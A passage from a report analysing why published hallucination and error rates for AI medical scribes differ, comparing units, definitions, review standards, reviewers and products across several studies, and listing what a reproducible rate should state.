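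The second-largest group consisted of 93 invented names and sexes. A scribe connected to the patient's record would usually have this information. It would also have the date of the visit, so it could legitimately replace "yesterday" with a date. Excluding the invented names and sexes lowers the share of notes affected from 31.3% to 27.3%, and excluding the invented dates as well lowers it to 24.8%. A connected scribe's rate could still differ from 24.8%, because the patient's record might prevent other errors or introduce new ones.

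Removing these two groups also changes which scribe has the highest error rate. Before the removal, 42.3% of Scribe C's notes and 40.4% of Scribe B's contained errors. Afterwards, the rates are 30.3% for C and 31.9% for B. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because Scribe A, which had the lowest rate at 21.3%, did not have to process audio.

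### The same possible errors under four review standards

To find out how much the review standard mattered, the researchers selected 115 of the 565 notes, with 1,295 possible errors in total. Claude Opus 5 reviewed these again with the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction. The researchers had also saved each model's separate verdicts from the original review, so they could compare four standards on the same material.

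| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5, strict** | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| **GPT-5.5, strict** | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| **Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits, strict** | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| **Claude Opus 5, lenient** | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction multiplied the number of confirmed errors by about 8.5. The lenient review confirmed every error the strict panel had confirmed, plus 889 more.

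The two instructions differ in how they define an error as well as in how much proof they require. Under the strict one, the model had to reject a possible error if it was in doubt or if the note was at all defensible, for example as a paraphrase, a justified inference or a normal way of writing notes. It also had to reject anything clinically unimportant. Under the lenient one, the model judged whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the point was minor or arguable. For text under the wrong heading, the share of possible errors confirmed rose from 4.3% with the strict instruction to 88.5% with the lenient one, probably because such text is usually defensible but a careful reviewer would still move it.

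The instruction probably has a smaller effect on plain inventions, which are easier to judge because a reviewer can look for the fact in the transcript. Of the 5,898 possible errors, the strict panel confirmed 24.6% of those found by the search for fabricated content. Under the lenient instruction, no category with at least 20 cases exceeded 94.3%, so the count of invented facts could have risen at most about fourfold. Plans recorded as completed actions are also fabrications under the codebook described earlier, but the strict panel confirmed only 4.5% of them, so their count could have risen much more.

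The choice of model also mattered. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 alone would have flagged almost twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 alone. Adding GPT-5.5 and the deciding model to Claude Opus 5 left the share of flagged notes at 27.8%, as five notes left the flagged group and five others joined it. The headline figure of 31.3% therefore depends heavily on the stricter of the two models, and a panel built around a less strict one might have produced a figure well over half.

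### What the clinicians' checks can show

The two clinicians who upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors also reviewed 13 possible errors that the panel had rated as important but rejected. They judged all 13 to be genuine without knowing which ones the panel had rejected.

The panel rejected 1,697 possible errors that it had rated as important. If all of them were real errors, the total would be 2,315 instead of 618. Thirteen cases are far too few to establish that they were, but those cases suggest that the two clinicians' own standard was closer to the lenient instruction than to the strict one.

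The two clinicians may also have accepted whatever they were shown. Between them they rejected only one of 46 items, and the researchers included no unfounded flags to test whether they would reject those. If the clinicians tended to agree with any flag that came with a quotation, their support for the 32 confirmed errors is also weaker evidence. One of them, Fox, designed the instrument, though the other had no part in the study.

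The 31.3% figure has several other limits. None of the consultations involved a real patient, and no clinician wrote notes on the same consultations for comparison. The panel ran only once, and a second run might produce a different count. Nobody measured how many errors the 12 searches missed.

The researchers sell evaluation tools through a company called Composo, which gives them an interest in showing that scribes make errors and that other people's error rates are hard to interpret. But they published their prompts, model versions and all 618 findings, so anyone can repeat the method on other notes. Outsiders cannot check the figures for each product, because the researchers withheld the notes and the products' names.

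### Published rates side by side

Published rates can also depend heavily on where a study draws the line between one kind of error and another. Kornblith and a team at the University of California, San Francisco (2025) had GPT-4 summarise 100 random emergency department visits from 2012 to 2023. They found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 10% and omissions in 47%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

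TechTarget reports a much lower rate from a study in which treating physicians gave feedback on 100 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. The physicians reported hallucinations in 2% of the summaries, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25%.

The hallucination rates differ by a factor of 21, but the two groups may have distinguished hallucinations from inaccuracies differently. If a summary says a planned scan was completed, one reviewer might call it a hallucination and another an inaccuracy. Combining the categories avoids this problem. Between 42% and 52% of the emergency summaries had at least one of the two errors, depending on how often both occurred in the same summary, compared with 20% to 22% of the hospital summaries. Newer software or busy physicians searching less for errors could explain the remaining difference, which is about two-fold.

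A headline can also omit what was counted and who or what checked it. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues about a tool from Epic, an electronic record software company, that summarises patients' charts in a seven-hospital health system. An automated detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 short facts and flagged 11.79% of them, about seven per summary. The 12% is therefore a share of facts, and the share of summaries with at least one flagged fact was probably far higher.

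The article describes nearly one in eight facts as fabricated, but 11.79% is an apparent rate, meaning the share of facts the detector flagged. In its final test, the detector disagreed with physicians on 9 of 295 facts. Assuming the same rate of disagreement throughout, the physicians' rate would be between about 8.7% (if every disagreement was a false flag) and 14.8% (if every one was a miss). Even that range is unreliable because the test covered only five summaries.

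The table puts these results next to the main rates from earlier sections. Only the Fox and colleagues row includes omissions.

| Study | Record | What counted | Unit | Reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asgari and colleagues** | Transcript | Content with no evidence in the transcript | Sentence | Two doctors, with a senior clinician for disputes | 1.47% |
| **Hospital summaries reported by TechTarget** | What the treating physician knew | Hallucinations, separate from inaccuracies | Summary | Treating physician | 2% |
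| **Pilot at the University of California, Davis** | Clinician's memory | Content that nobody discussed | Note | The clinician who saw the patient | 11.5% |
| **Epic tool described by Yesil Science** | Patient's chart | Facts that the detector flagged | Short fact | Automated detector | 11.8% |
| **Vachhani and colleagues** | Transcript | Unsupported claims, with inferences accepted or rejected | Claim | Automated judges | 9.1% or 35.2% |
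| **Palm and colleagues** | Recording | Inaccuracies due to hallucinated content | Note | Two clinicians | 31% |
| **Fox and colleagues** | Transcript | Any error that survived strict review | Note | Panel of language models | 31.3% |
| **Kornblith and team** | Emergency department record | Hallucinations, separate from inaccuracies | Summary | Researchers | 42% |
| ***Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*** | Staff members' memory | Having come across a hallucination | Staff member | Survey respondents | 47% |

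The highest figure in the table is the share of surveyed staff who reported hallucinations, not the share of notes that contained them. Only a fifth of those staff said hallucinations were frequent, or about 9% of all respondents.

### How much each factor contributes

Any two rows in the table differ in more than one respect, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the unit or the reviewer. To do that, researchers have to change one factor and keep the rest the same. The next table gives the clearest examples of such comparisons.

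| Factor | Comparison | Results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | Share of text and share of samples, in the nursing study described earlier | 2.35% and 8.56% | 3.6 |
| **Definition** | Rehabilitation documents with "deductions" left out or counted | 9.0% and 28.7% of phrases | 3.2 |
| **Review standard** | Strict and lenient instructions to one model | 27.8% and 96.5% of notes | 3.5 |
| **Reviewer** | Two models with one strict instruction | 27.8% and 54.8% of notes | 2.0 |
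| **Setting** | Simulated American and British consultations, same scribes and reviewers | 28.3% and 43.4% of notes | 1.5 |
| **Software** | Two ways of prompting a model for rehabilitation documents | 1.4% and 6.3% of phrases | 4.4 |

Changing the unit can affect a rate much more than the table suggests. The earlier conversion of the 1.47% sentence rate to a share of notes gave 23% to 35%, which is 16 to 24 times as high. If the highest published rate, 61.6%, is a share of documents, the difference in units alone could account for most of the forty-fold spread. But it can't explain why rates that all count whole notes or summaries range from 2% to 42%.

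Published rates depend partly on how a study defines hallucination. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, a study of inpatient rehabilitation, sorted 1,190 clinically relevant phrases into 107 hallucinations, 234 deductions and 849 that were neither. Counting every deduction as unsupported would roughly triple the hallucination rate, from 9% to 29%, without changing any labels. Vachhani and colleagues found a slightly larger ratio between two judges' rates, though their comparison was less controlled.

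Human reviewers probably differ from one another at least as much as the two language models did. Bergman and colleagues found a four-fold gap between an automated judge and clinicians, but we can't use it to estimate how much human reviewers differ, because the judge and the clinicians also searched for errors differently and probably had different thresholds for what counts as one.

The reference standard should have a large effect on the measured fabrication rate, but the evidence described earlier is indirect. In a direct test, the same reviewers would check the same AI notes against the audio and then against the scribe's transcript. None of the studies in the first table did this.

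Search effort is also largely unmeasured. Fox and colleagues applied all four standards to the same list of possible errors, so their experiment could not measure how many errors a different search would find. The difference could be large. They report that Kernberg and colleagues found 23.6 errors per case in notes by ChatGPT-4, whereas *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* found 2.9 per note in two commercial scribes. Kernberg's experts checked the notes against a prepared list of everything a note should report. In the other study, medical residents acted out the visit, then read the draft and flagged the errors they noticed. People who work through a list will find more omissions than people who rely on noticing them, but the two studies also tested different software.

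Measured rates differ between settings, although nobody has isolated the cause. The American and British consultations in the table came from separate collections, so they differed in accent, length, medical problems and recording conditions. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a Japanese study, applied the method that produced the 1.47% rate to discharge summaries based on written records. The researchers warn against comparing their rate directly with the original, even though both studies used the same labels for errors, because the language, type of document and software all differed.

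Some of the spread in published rates comes from real differences between systems, not just from measurement. In the rehabilitation study, two ways of prompting produced hallucination rates of 1.4% and 6.3%, and the remaining documents had a combined rate of about 19%. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors found 54 hallucinations in one experiment and 3 in another of the same size. Kornblith and colleagues found that 33% of GPT-4's summaries had no errors of any kind, compared with 10% of those by the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

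Even a single system's output can vary from one run to the next. When clinicians regenerated 385 summaries with the Epic tool, only 37.9% of the new versions had the same meaning as the old ones. An evaluator who checks one draft per patient therefore sees only one of the drafts the tool might have written.

The ratios in the table can't simply be multiplied. The lenient instruction led to 8.5 times as many confirmed errors but only 3.5 times as many flagged notes, because many of the extra errors were in notes that already had one and no rate can exceed 100%. A factor therefore can't change the share of notes flagged as much when that share is already high.

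### Two products under one instrument

Fox and colleagues argue that differences between instruments are large enough to produce the disagreements between published studies. Their main example is the share of errors that are omissions. This share was 86.3% in the study by Kernberg and colleagues, 76.3% in Anderson's test of five scribes, 83% and 54% for the two products in the study by Biro and colleagues, and 23.1% in the census of three scribes.

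Biro and colleagues' study is a good test of the argument because the same people reviewed two products under the same rules. Residents read each of 11 scripts twice to each product, which gave 22 notes per product. Two reviewers then sorted every error the residents flagged.

| Type of error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| **Omission** | 55 | 33 |
| **Addition** | 3 | 7 |
| **Wrong output** | 4 | 6 |
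| **Irrelevant or misplaced text** | 4 | 15 |
| **All errors** | 66 | 61 |
| **Errors per note** | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Two products measured with the same instrument had omission shares 29 percentage points apart. That is almost as wide as the 32-point range, from 54% to 86%, across all the human-reviewed studies, which used different products and instruments. In the experiment with four standards, the omission share varied by only about 12 points, from 22.3% to 33.9%. These results don't support the claim that instruments explain most of the spread in omission shares, but they don't rule it out, because the experiment changed only the review and not the search.

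The 29-point gap between the products is imprecise. Treating every error as independent gives a 95% interval of about 14 to 45 points, and the true uncertainty is greater because the errors come from only 11 scripts. The gap also depends on which error categories are used. Kernberg and colleagues had no category for misplaced text. Without that category, omissions would make up 89% of product A's errors and 72% of product B's, and the gap would shrink to 17 points.

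The low share of omissions in the census probably comes mostly from the instrument. The strict panel confirmed 6.1% of the possible errors from the search for omissions and 24.6% of those from the search for fabricated content. If it had confirmed 24.6% of both, omissions would have made up about 44% of the total instead of 23.1%.

For commercial scribes, the choice of instrument seems to affect the headline rate at least as much as the choice of product, though five products are a small sample. The evidence for this is stronger for the number of errors than for their type. The two products Biro and colleagues tested with one instrument had almost the same number of errors per note. The three scribes in the census differed about two-fold in the share of notes affected, and some of that may come from the way they received the consultations. Switching one model from the strict to the lenient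 instruction had a larger effect than either of these differences between products.

The comparison is inconclusive for fabrications alone. Product A made 7 errors that were either additions or wrong outputs, and product B made 13. If both products made such errors at the same rate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time. The overall error rate, about three per note for both products, doesn't show whether one fabricates more than the other.

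### What a usable rate has to state

A rate is usable if a reader can work out how to reproduce it. The entries below describe the hypothetical review from the section on correcting for reviewers' errors, with invented details added.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| **Product and dates** | Release 4.2 of the scribe, unedited drafts from 2 to 27 March |
| **Encounters** | 190 visits chosen at random from 4,000, one draft from each, and 31 other patients who refused recording |
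| **Record** | Audio, with the clinician's same-day answers for silent examinations |
| **Definition** | The strict rule in the published codebook, with inferences also counted separately |
| **Search** | Every sentence checked against the recording |
| **Reviewers** | One trained nurse per note, who flagged 80 of 100 fabricated test sentences and 10 of 500 sound ones |
| **Count and unit** | 174 of 5,500 sentences flagged, or 3.2% |
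| **Corrected rate** | 1.5% of sentences, with a 95% interval from 0% to 3.3% |

The dates matter because a version number may not be available. Fox and colleagues could not obtain one for any of their three products, and the Japanese researchers had no access to the version or settings of the model their product used.

The reporting checklist by Khoruzhaya and colleagues covers much of this. It has 24 items, four of them optional, and requires researchers to report how they detected hallucinations. It reflects expert agreement that studies should measure both how often hallucinations occur and how much they matter clinically. At least two independent experts should do each review. Studies that use an automated judge should report its version, its prompts, its agreement with people and its stability over repeated runs.

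Of the 216 publications reviewed to inform the checklist, 98% did not refer to any reporting standard. The checklist also has gaps. Its item descriptions do not include the unit used to calculate a hallucination rate. Researchers are also expected to justify the sample size with a power calculation, which suits a comparison between two systems better than an estimate of one system's rate. All 11 experts on the panel worked in one country, and nobody had tried the checklist on real papers before publication.

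Health authorities have begun to ask for rates. According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England's guidance requires an organisation that adopts a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to keep auditing its own notes. The guidance sets no standard for calculating the rate, so two suppliers could comply with figures that can't be compared. A workshop report from the MHRA also notes the lack of established standards for benchmarking scribes.

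The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in July 2026 that few independent studies had evaluated the accuracy of AI note-taking tools. It added that policymakers need more information about the tools' performance to decide how much oversight is appropriate.

Without waiting for a standard, a buyer can ask every supplier for the items in the table, or run one published instrument on all the products it is considering. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on language models to search and review their 565 notes. A hospital that repeated this with real visits would send full transcripts to two outside companies, so it would need data protection agreements first. It would also need more notes than the sample of 115, which gave an interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. That is too wide to distinguish two products whose rates differ by ten percentage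 points.
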